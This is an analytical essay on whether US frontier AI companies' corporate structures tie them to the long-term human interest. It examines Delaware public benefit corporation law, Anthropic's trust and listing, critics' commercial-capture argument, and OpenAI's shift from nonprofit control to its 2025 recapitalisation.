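# Do US AI Organisations Serve the Long-Term Human Interest? Corporate Structures and Public Alternatives

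## What would it mean for an AI company to be built to serve the public?

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the United States. The American frontier developers, meaning organisations that train models at or near the highest level of capability, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all state a mission of benefiting humanity in very similar words, although Google's parent is a conventional for-profit corporation, OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic combines an unusual corporate form with a trust. The wording of a mission therefore reveals little about what a company must do.

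Some critics argue that once a safety-focused developer is subject to commercial pressure, no American developer remains whose structure ties it to humanity's long-term interest. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made this argument topical. Judging it requires knowing how corporate law determines who chooses a company's leaders, to whom they owe duties, and who can sue them.

### Who controls an ordinary company

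Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose corporate statute sets their default rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs its management. The board usually chooses the officers, including the chief executive, who in turn hire everyone else. Shareholders elect the directors, and they can normally remove a director by majority vote without giving a reason. A company's charter can change this, for instance by giving one class of shares the right to elect certain directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without giving a reason. Anthropic's trust relies on this provision.

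Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a defined purpose or group. They must not use their position for private gain, and they must inform themselves before deciding. In an ordinary company, they owe this duty to the shareholders. In a discussion of Anthropic, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis quotes a July 2026 ruling by the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (*Berkeley Law professor*, 2026). He told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate, because the offer so far exceeded their advisers' valuation (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

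The duty constrains directors most when a whole company is being sold. In daily business it leaves them a lot of room, because courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, and directors can defend most cautious choices as good for the company in the long run. But the pressures on directors all push them toward shareholders' interests. When Anthropic announced its trust, it observed that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that directors often receive part of their pay in shares.

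Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but people who have no dealings with it cannot. Economists call the harms and benefits that fall on these outsiders externalities, and factory pollution is the textbook example. Anthropic argues that the larger the externalities, the less the default rules serve the general public, and that AI may produce externalities of unprecedented size before law and custom adapt.

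### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders, in 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that already trade publicly or plan to soon. Those that went public before Anthropic, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the leading AI companies.

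The rules that distinguish public benefit corporations from other Delaware corporations are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. The latest amendments to that law, in force since August 2026, changed only three sections, all outside this subchapter, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

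A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute does not rank these three. It defines public benefit broadly, as a positive effect on any category of people, communities or interests other than shareholders as such, so a company can more or less write its own and later change it. Anthropic promised in its 2021 charter, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes from copies of the state filings, to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

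Directors get strong protection in return. Under the safe harbour in section 365(b), a director who balances these interests satisfies the duty to shareholders and the company if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a director "interested". Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith when the director had no conflict of interest. This matters because a Delaware company can shield its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

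The first ruling on these duties came only in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, the case from which Gadinis quotes. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reports that MPower, a PBC that finances student loans, was running short of cash. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of the shares, offered rescue money on terms that would let them take nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors accepted, and other shareholders sued, essentially arguing that the committee should have looked for better offers. The court dismissed the case. It held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price when control changes hands, because such a duty would contradict their duty to balance. It also read the "sound judgment" clause as a bar on waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets essentially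 nothing in exchange.

The plaintiffs in the leading case wanted more money, but the same safe harbour would protect directors against a shareholder who wanted more caution. Such a shareholder may face a further obstacle, because the court faulted the plaintiffs for challenging only how well the directors had informed themselves about price, when the directors had three interests to inform themselves about. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, also stress that the suit did not challenge the directors' balancing of those interests as a whole. Read literally, the court's reasoning could also defeat a complaint that attacked only a board's neglect of public safety, though no judge had to decide that.

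At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement that sets out its public benefit objectives, the board's standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of its success. It need not publish the statement or have it audited by an outside party unless its charter or bylaws require it. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, objects that Delaware does not make companies turn their benefit into measurable standards. That slightly overstates the gap, since the board must adopt standards of some kind and report against them, though it chooses those standards and assesses its own results.

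To have standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to enforce the balancing duty, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million where that is less. Open Casebook notes that shareholders of an ordinary company face no such minimum when they sue on its behalf. For a company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock, which only a handful of investors could hold. Once the company lists, plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock, or 0.0004% of the company. Listing therefore makes it much easier to sue over the duty. A well-funded campaign group could buy enough shares to qualify, although plaintiffs suing on the company's behalf must usually also have owned shares when the board acted.

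Only shareholders can sue to make the board respect the company's mission. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a model may sue for negligence, for example, but has no standing to enforce the mission.

### Nonprofit control, purpose trusts and golden shares

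Three other devices change who holds power over a company, and a company can combine them with PBC status.

A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money but may not distribute profits to the people who run it, and its directors owe their fiduciary duty to its stated purpose. It must also file annual public documents, which a PBC need not do. State attorneys general, who supervise charitable assets, act as enforcers in place of shareholders. A nonprofit controls a for-profit company if it can choose the company's directors, even without owning most of the equity. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company while owning 26% of it.

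In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees betray them. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so in Delaware the trust document or the court appoints an "enforcer" who can sue. Under the Delaware text that Counsel Stack reproduces, people may by default ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer only if they have an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without equity that elects four of the company's seven directors, is a purpose trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, explains that the trust agreement lets the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough equity for long enough enforce it, but not the general public.

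A golden share has little or no economic value but lets its holder block certain decisions or choose directors. Britain devised it in the 1980s to keep some control over the state industries it was selling, according to the public radio station WTJX (2025), and the Atlantic Council lists the defence contractor BAE and Brazil's aircraft maker Embraer among the companies that have had one. The United States obtained its first in 2025, as a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* describes the terms. The government appoints one director and can veto plant closures, a move of the headquarters and the transfer of jobs abroad. Within months, U.S. Steel announced that it would close its plant in Granite City, Illinois, where 800 people worked, but the administration used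 its veto and the company complied. The golden share acts fastest of all these devices, but it can only stop the things on its list, and its holder can use it for whatever ends it has at the time.

### Permission, obligation and structural alignment

Anthropic has written that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form legally permits directors to weigh the public interest, but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to care. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) goes further, saying that PBC directors "can and must" balance competing interests. Both are right, because directors must weigh the public interest but are not required to reach a particular result. A board can therefore fulfil its duty by studying a danger carefully and then accepting it.

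Structural alignment is a stricter standard. An organisation meets it if its control rights, finances and legal duties would make it serve the long-term human interest even at a cost and under different leaders. Conscientious leaders are not enough, because they retire, sell or lose their jobs. Safe models are not enough either, because they may reflect skilled engineering at a firm that would drop the effort if it stopped being profitable. A good record is weak evidence of structural alignment when good conduct has also been good business, as it has for some developers. Gadinis, for example, describes Anthropic as selling "trust and predictability", largely to banks, insurers and drugmakers. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly. A poor record does not prove that an organisation lacks structural alignment,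 since a structurally aligned one could still make serious mistakes.

Five questions make the idea usable. They are the five tests:

1. What is the organisation's legal purpose? A purpose that ranks safety above revenue binds more tightly than one that sets the two side by side.
2. Who controls it? The answer lies with whoever can replace the board, which may not be whoever owns the most.
3. Whose money does it depend on? Investors, suppliers, customers or equity-holding staff may decide what a mission-driven organisation does in practice, whatever its charter provides. That state is commercial capture.
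4. Who can enforce the purpose? A duty that nobody outside the company can bring to court depends on the goodwill of the people inside.
5. How hard is the arrangement to undo? PBC status scores poorly here. In the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), an ordinary company still needed the votes of two-thirds of its stock to become a PBC. The present subchapter has no special vote for entering the form or for leaving it, so the usual rule for charter amendments applies: board approval and a majority of the outstanding stock.

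### A delay that costs a fifth of revenue

A hypothetical AI developer has revenue of $50 billion a year. A month before a launch, its safety staff tell the board that the new model could help attackers in ways the safeguards do not catch. A fix would take most of a year and cost $10 billion in lost sales. No regulation forbids the release.

The board of an ordinary company may delay the launch if it can argue that delay protects shareholders, since a disaster would bring lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps a ban. That is often true, but the argument doesn't hold in the case that worries critics, where the harm would fall on strangers and never cost the company anything. In that case, the directors' duty to shareholders doesn't require them to delay, and announcing that they were giving up $10 billion purely for humanity's sake would invite a lawsuit. Only shareholders with enough votes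 to replace the board could force a delay, and they could equally force the launch.

If the company is a PBC, its directors may openly delay the launch for the public's sake, and the safe harbour protects them. They must weigh the danger, but they don't have to delay, and the safe harbour equally protects an informed decision to launch. A shareholder with the required stake could sue over a launch, with some hope of success if the board had never looked at the safety report or if a director stood to gain personally. Otherwise the suit would probably fail. Shareholders also still elect the board, unless someone else holds that power, so if a delay loses $10 billion in sales, they can replace the directors at the next opportunity.

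Under nonprofit control, the nonprofit's directors can replace a company board that insists on launching. Whether they must depends on the nonprofit's purpose. If it puts safety first and the evidence is clear, their fiduciary duty points towards delay. They might still conclude in good faith that the $10 billion would pay for research that does more good, and a court would hesitate to overrule them. If they abandoned the purpose, an attorney general could sue, but the public could not. A nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company also loses money with every month of delay, and its directors may sit on the company's board as well. Many do at OpenAI, about which the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Even if the directors use their legal power, they may not prevail. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief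 executive in November 2023, but he was back within days.

A trust that elects most of the board could, like the nonprofit, change the directors but not order the delay. An outsider could stop the launch that week only by holding a golden share with a veto over model releases and choosing to use it.

### Whose interest, and who measures it?

All this assumes that delay serves the long-term human interest, and people who share that goal can disagree about whether it does. Delay also postpones any good the model would do, for instance in medicine. A less careful rival may take the customers, and Kreps wonders whether competition from permissive Chinese models will lead American companies to rethink their guardrails. There is no agreed way to weigh the interests of people alive now against those of later generations, whereas profit is measured in dollars, reported on a fixed date and audited.

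People who apply a vague purpose can interpret it to suit themselves. Marquis complains that missions as broad as those of OpenAI and Anthropic can justify almost any course of action, and Kreps describes a Silicon Valley bubble whose members sincerely believe that their work is for humanity's good. A board of such people could approve the launch in the example believing that it honoured the mission. Marquis would require specific, dated targets in the governing documents, with bonuses that depend on them. Such targets would work for things a company can measure, such as its carbon footprint or bias in a model's answers. They are poorly suited to rare catastrophes, because a company can meet every target up to the day of the disaster. Anthropic has written that it built its trust mainly with extreme events in mind.

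Accounts of the human interest differ, but almost all of them rule out mass death and a permanent loss of human control over AI. For dangers of that kind, it is fair to ask of any developer whether someone with no money at stake has both the power and the duty to stop the developer. For ordinary decisions, such as how fast to release AI systems and whom to serve first, a legal structure can settle who decides but not which decision is right.

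## Why do critics say that no American AI developer is?

The founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, feared what companies such as Google and Meta would do with AI, and promised to develop it in humanity's interest. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay that first appeared in *The Guardian* in 2026, argue that market incentives then co-opted both companies, which now guard future investor value rather than the public interest. Spelled out, the argument from commercial capture has five steps:

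1. Frontier development needs more capital than donors supply.
2. Those who provide capital, computing power and scarce talent gain influence over a developer, whatever its charter provides.
3. Formal safeguards yield when they cost enough.
4. The developers founded for the sake of safety were the best candidates to resist.
5. If commercial interests have captured even those, no American developer is left whose structure ties it to humanity's long-term interest.

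Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, assert in a few sentences that AI developers have been captured, and devote most of their essay to a remedy, public ownership. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) gives the fullest account of how capture happens. Other critics focus on the companies' sincerity or their influence over regulation.

### Frontier AI costs more than donors will give

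The evidence for the first step is strong. OpenAI started out on donations and later justified its move to a for-profit structure by saying that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it published its prospectus in October 2026, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the listing raised a record $81.3 billion and a private share sale another $26 billion. For comparison, Schneier and Sanders put the entire research portfolio that Congress manages at $200 billion.

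Profits can make a developer less dependent on investors, but only by making it more dependent on customers. Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and still held $131 billion when it filed. But its computing commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so it has to keep growing fast.

The first step also applies only to organisations that want to be at the frontier. A laboratory that studied only smaller models could fund itself with grants, so a safety-minded company needs a reason for not doing the same.

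### The case for a safety-minded company at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. Since many organisations can build it, one that abstains leaves those choices to others. He says a careful company at the frontier can publish safety techniques for rivals to adopt, attract talented people whom rivals then want to win back, and give the public detailed analyses of the risks. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

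Amodei's best evidence comes from recruiting. When candidates join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says a similar dynamic appears only "sometimes" among customers.

Others put more weight on customers. If banks and insurers want models that behave predictably, caution earns revenue and commercial pressure supports the mission. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as leaked data or unreliable answers. But a bank has little incentive to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help someone else build a weapon, unless the law creates one or the bank fears a scandal.

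Amodei admits that being ahead lets a company do more to raise others' safety standards but also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to race to the top, and that it leads other companies to run both races. He thinks the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are still woefully inadequate. He also points out that, on Amodei's own account, the strategy works to some extent from second place.

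The answer depends on how much a leading developer speeds up its rivals and how much more careful it makes them, and neither man can quantify either effect. Amodei's recruiting stories suggest that rivals will copy practices that help them hire, but don't show that they will copy one that costs them a large share of their sales.

Critics stress that even if the strategy is right, a company that has to stay at the frontier to do good must also bring in enough money to stay there. Its leaders can then sincerely defend almost any commercial decision as a way to remain at the frontier.

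### How suppliers and staff gain a hold

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift" as the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. By their explanation, this can happen even when most shareholders want to keep those commitments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bidder wants to buy a clean company, make it pollute, and share some of the extra profit by paying above the market price. One small shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling. She would give up $5,000 to keep the company clean if the choice were hers alone, but her shares have one chance in ten thousand of deciding the outcome, so refusing to sell is worth only 50 cents to her. She sells, and the other shareholders do the same for the same reason.

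Directors who foresee such a bid will raise profits by polluting first, so that nobody can outbid them. They may pollute even when they expect no bid, because they believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder can resist by writing the commitment into the charter, issuing shares with unequal votes, or entrenching a board like that of a charitable foundation. All of these take power from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic built similar defences, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that those defences guarded against the wrong people.

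Because young companies can rarely pay scarce engineers and computing suppliers enough in cash, and have trouble borrowing from banks, they pay them partly in shares. An engineer with shares stands to gain enormously from a risky success, whereas one on a plain salary would gain little and would lose a job if the company collapsed, and so has reason to favour caution. The Harvard chapter calls staff and suppliers who are paid in shares "superstakeholders". They want profit as other shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or their servers. In 2023, OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him after employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its supplier of computing power.

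This account is persuasive about who has leverage but weaker on how they use it. The chapter states that its explanation of what happened at OpenAI is speculative. Employees may have feared for their shares or thought the dismissal unjust. Scarce engineers could also use the same threat to quit to stop a reckless launch, and a company that attracts recruits through its safety practices should have more employees willing to do so.

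Wealth may weaken that willingness. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, so a safety decision that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost them about $23 billion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, told NPR that the stock price will react to decisions that improve safety but reduce profits, and that investors will then have reason to exert pressure. The listing therefore adds the dispersed shareholders of Hart and Zingales's theory to the existing superstakeholders.

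Companies' choice of research topics is another sign of commercial influence, though a weak one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that business incentives increasingly shape the research priorities of leading AI companies, and that only 4% of the corporate papers it reviewed address high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation. But the figure for academic papers was 6%, which suggests that much of the neglect has causes other than the profit motive.

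Founder control is the developers' main answer to pressure from investors. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Investors knew this and still paid a record sum, so investing does not always bring control. They may have paid because they expected the mission to cost them little.

But founder control cannot protect a mission from the founders themselves. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. ABC News reports that they have committed to donate 80% of their wealth. This weakens their personal financial motive, although a higher share price would still give them more to donate. Tallarita also warns that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for further tests. Above all,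 structural alignment requires good conduct under different leaders, and an arrangement that depends on particular founders does not meet that requirement.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers two ways to weaken the superstakeholders' interest in profit. A company could give staff more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. Someone would then have to measure safety, and share awards that typically pay out after three years would not restrain a researcher whose work becomes dangerous only after ten. Alternatively, a company could pay staff in cash and borrow on terms that would cost existing shareholders money if it drifted from its mission. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission.

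Such borrowing is difficult because too few lenders are willing to accept lower returns. The chapter notes that some ordinary members of the public might be willing, but private start-ups cannot raise money from them. A listed company can, so this is less of an obstacle for Anthropic now than when the chapter appeared.

### Do safeguards yield when they cost enough?

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is usually stated in a way that nothing could refute. Critics can say that a safeguard failed because it cost too much, or that it held because it did not yet cost enough. The claim can be tested only if someone specifies how much a safeguard must cost before it fails, such as the $10 billion in lost sales from a year's delay.

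Critics most often cite OpenAI's 2023 crisis. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein, sees in it both the promise and the limits of nonprofit control. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues more harshly that a company will get rid of any internal safety team unless its basic structure includes a power that can counterbalance the chief executive. Almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the company replaced its original board. The article proposes keeping the top-level board or trust and adding safety units that report directly to it, modeled on independent government agencies.

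One crisis at one company cannot establish a general rule. The public record is also biased, because the press reports boardroom revolts but not launches that directors quietly prevented. Companies also have an incentive to publicise their sacrifices, which biases the record the other way. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, judges that it sometimes does the right thing to its own short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

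Amodei acknowledges the pressure. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), says that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and Quartz, a business news site, reports that he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap" in a January 2026 essay. On the day of the listing, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over safety and would not bend to business or political pressure.

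Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it clearly comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". That inference is too quick, because a listing exposes a company to the stock market but also supplies cash that could carry it through a long delay. Amodei claims this benefit himself.

The prospectus gives the critics stronger evidence. Mowshowitz finds that it plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so its emphasis reflects securities law more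 than Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic's reluctance to slow down unilaterally matters more, because it means that the company's plan for how fast to develop AI already allows for what its competitors will do.

### Were the safety-focused companies the best candidates?

Critics disagree about the fourth step more than they seem to notice. Schneier and Sanders describe founders whom the market turned away from a public purpose. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience. Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a public affairs dean, doubts in RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* that Anthropic's warnings were ever a constraint, because they coincide so neatly with its commercial interests. Some critics within the AI safety community call the company untrustworthy, saying that its leaders have quietly weakened earlier commitments. They want employees to demand stronger governance.

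The argument from capture, that no private developer can hold out against commercial pressure, depends on the founders having been sincere. If sincere and well-informed founders built defences against that pressure and lost anyway, other founders should expect the same. The failure of insincere founders reveals little about what a better group could achieve, so a more damning case against particular leaders gives less support to the general claim.

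The developers with the best intentions did not necessarily have the best structures. A developer with more modest ideals might have more stable funding or a board that is harder to replace. Critics would have to examine every other American developer before concluding that none serves the long-term human interest.

### Does it follow that none is left?

Capture comes in degrees, but in the final step critics treat it as all or nothing. One developer might accept a delay that costs $1 billion but refuse one that costs $10 billion, while another might refuse both. Commercial interests influence both developers, but the difference could matter a great deal if a short delay would fix the danger. Commercial influence over pricing also need not extend to every safety decision.

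The conclusion could still be true, because structural alignment is a demanding standard that a company can fail to meet without anyone having captured it. A board that the law only requires to weigh the public interest may honour that interest for decades and then stop. Critics can therefore be right that no developer meets the standard but wrong, or at least premature, in saying that investors and staff already dictate what the safety-focused companies do.

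Even if the critics are right, AI will not necessarily turn out badly. Airlines are ordinary profit-seeking companies, and passengers rely on regulators and liability law to protect them, rather than on the airlines' charters. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* similarly concludes that citizens who think AI seriously threatens society should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

Some critics reply that companies will also capture the rules. Hermle, in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, accepts that leading laboratories seek profits, but argues that people should therefore place less hope in the companies' internal governance and scrutinise their policy advice more closely. Sheehan observes that audits and licences burden small entrants more than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so regulation can protect such a company from competition.

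Karpf applies the point to Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators should work inside each frontier company with employee-level access. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks, but they are there because the government requires it. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the company's staff would soon apply for jobs there, and that evaluators paid the same would depend on the same funders as the company.

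These objections apply most strongly to voluntary schemes. Amodei now proposes to require embedded evaluators by law, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. He would leave states free to go further in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticises Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with him on both points. An interested party can propose a good rule, and legislators can judge it by whether it binds the company that proposed it. A statute would not close the pay gap that Karpf describes, though public funding for the evaluators could end their dependence on the industry.

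Hart and Zingales argue that corporate purpose matters because governments cannot regulate every harm perfectly, and because avoiding a harm is sometimes far cheaper than cleaning it up. Not burning coal, for example, costs less than scrubbing the pollution from the air afterwards. AI companies face comparable choices while designing and training a model, often before any regulator knows there is something to inspect.

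## What became of nonprofit control at OpenAI?

Critics use OpenAI as their main example of an organisation putting money before its mission. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business but has less say over it than before, and investors and staff own most of it.

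### Capped profits

By 2019, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a return only up to a cap, and any profit beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could become at most $1 billion. Few investments ever do that well, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale. In that case, its leaders wanted the public to get most of the gains.

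The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, under rules meant to protect it from commercial pressure. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and only those without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements putting the subsidiary's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles, first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". These terms were stricter than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC).

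But the terms did not limit how much OpenAI could come to depend on one investor. By autumn 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder.

### A dismissal that lasted four days

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

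The crisis does not prove that a safety-minded board cannot stop an AI company, though critics often treat it as proof. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Staff and investors therefore did not overrule a decision to withhold a dangerous model, and nobody knows whether they would have. The board had also given employees little reason to take its side. If it had published evidence of a serious danger, it might at least have divided them.

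Even so, the crisis exposed a weakness whatever the board's motives, because staff could make the same threat over a delayed launch. The Decoder adds that leading researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the months after the crisis, warning that the company was putting growth ahead of safety. Their departures removed people who might have backed a cautious board in the next dispute.

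### The plan to give up control

In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit's control. OpenAI set out its plan that December. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the subsidiary would become a PBC, and the nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares, which would pay for separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders cited the need for capital. They also argued, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded.

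Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* lists Elon Musk, civil society leaders, former employees and legal scholars among those who opposed ending nonprofit control. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's nonprofit chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

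The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission, yet the plan to give up control went ahead while they were in charge. State officials did more than the directors to stop it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and OpenAI describes nearly a year of dialogue with them. The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI was a charity, whereas an ordinary public benefit corporation could have rewritten its purpose without asking any official.

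On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, meaning a reorganisation of who owns what in the company. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, and its investors and employees exchanged their capped interests for ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, whose members include a former OpenAI employee, had fought the original plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the plan and the outcome:

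| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Choice of directors and approval of safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
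| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No special right |

The group calls the result a substantial improvement on the plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It particularly regrets the loss of control over AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. Under the earlier exclusion, the nonprofit could have chosen not to commercialise it.

### Legal purpose

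OpenAI now does better on the first of the five tests than Delaware's PBC law requires. The company and the Foundation have the same mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI on 27 October, also requires the company's charter to make directors consider only that mission on safety and security issues, where they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment. If delaying a dangerous model would cost $10 billion in sales, OpenAI's board must ignore the shareholders' loss when making the decision.

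How much this rule achieves depends on what counts as a safety issue. The memorandum counts everything the Foundation's safety committee decides, but does not otherwise define the term. Withholding a model clearly qualifies, but lobbying against a safety law may not. Not For Private Gain called for the rule to cover such lobbying explicitly.

The mission also lets directors reintroduce commercial considerations, since they may believe that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead. They would then count lost revenue as harm to the mission, and it would be hard to prove in court that they were acting for the shareholders.

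The OpenAI Charter addresses this danger. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Both states made the company adopt the Charter as its guide to carrying out the mission. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, which legally binds its directors, and Not For Private Gain concludes that the promise is therefore not legally binding.

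### Control

The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors because it holds a special class of shares, Class N. While the Foundation holds these shares, the company also needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or issue more Class N shares.

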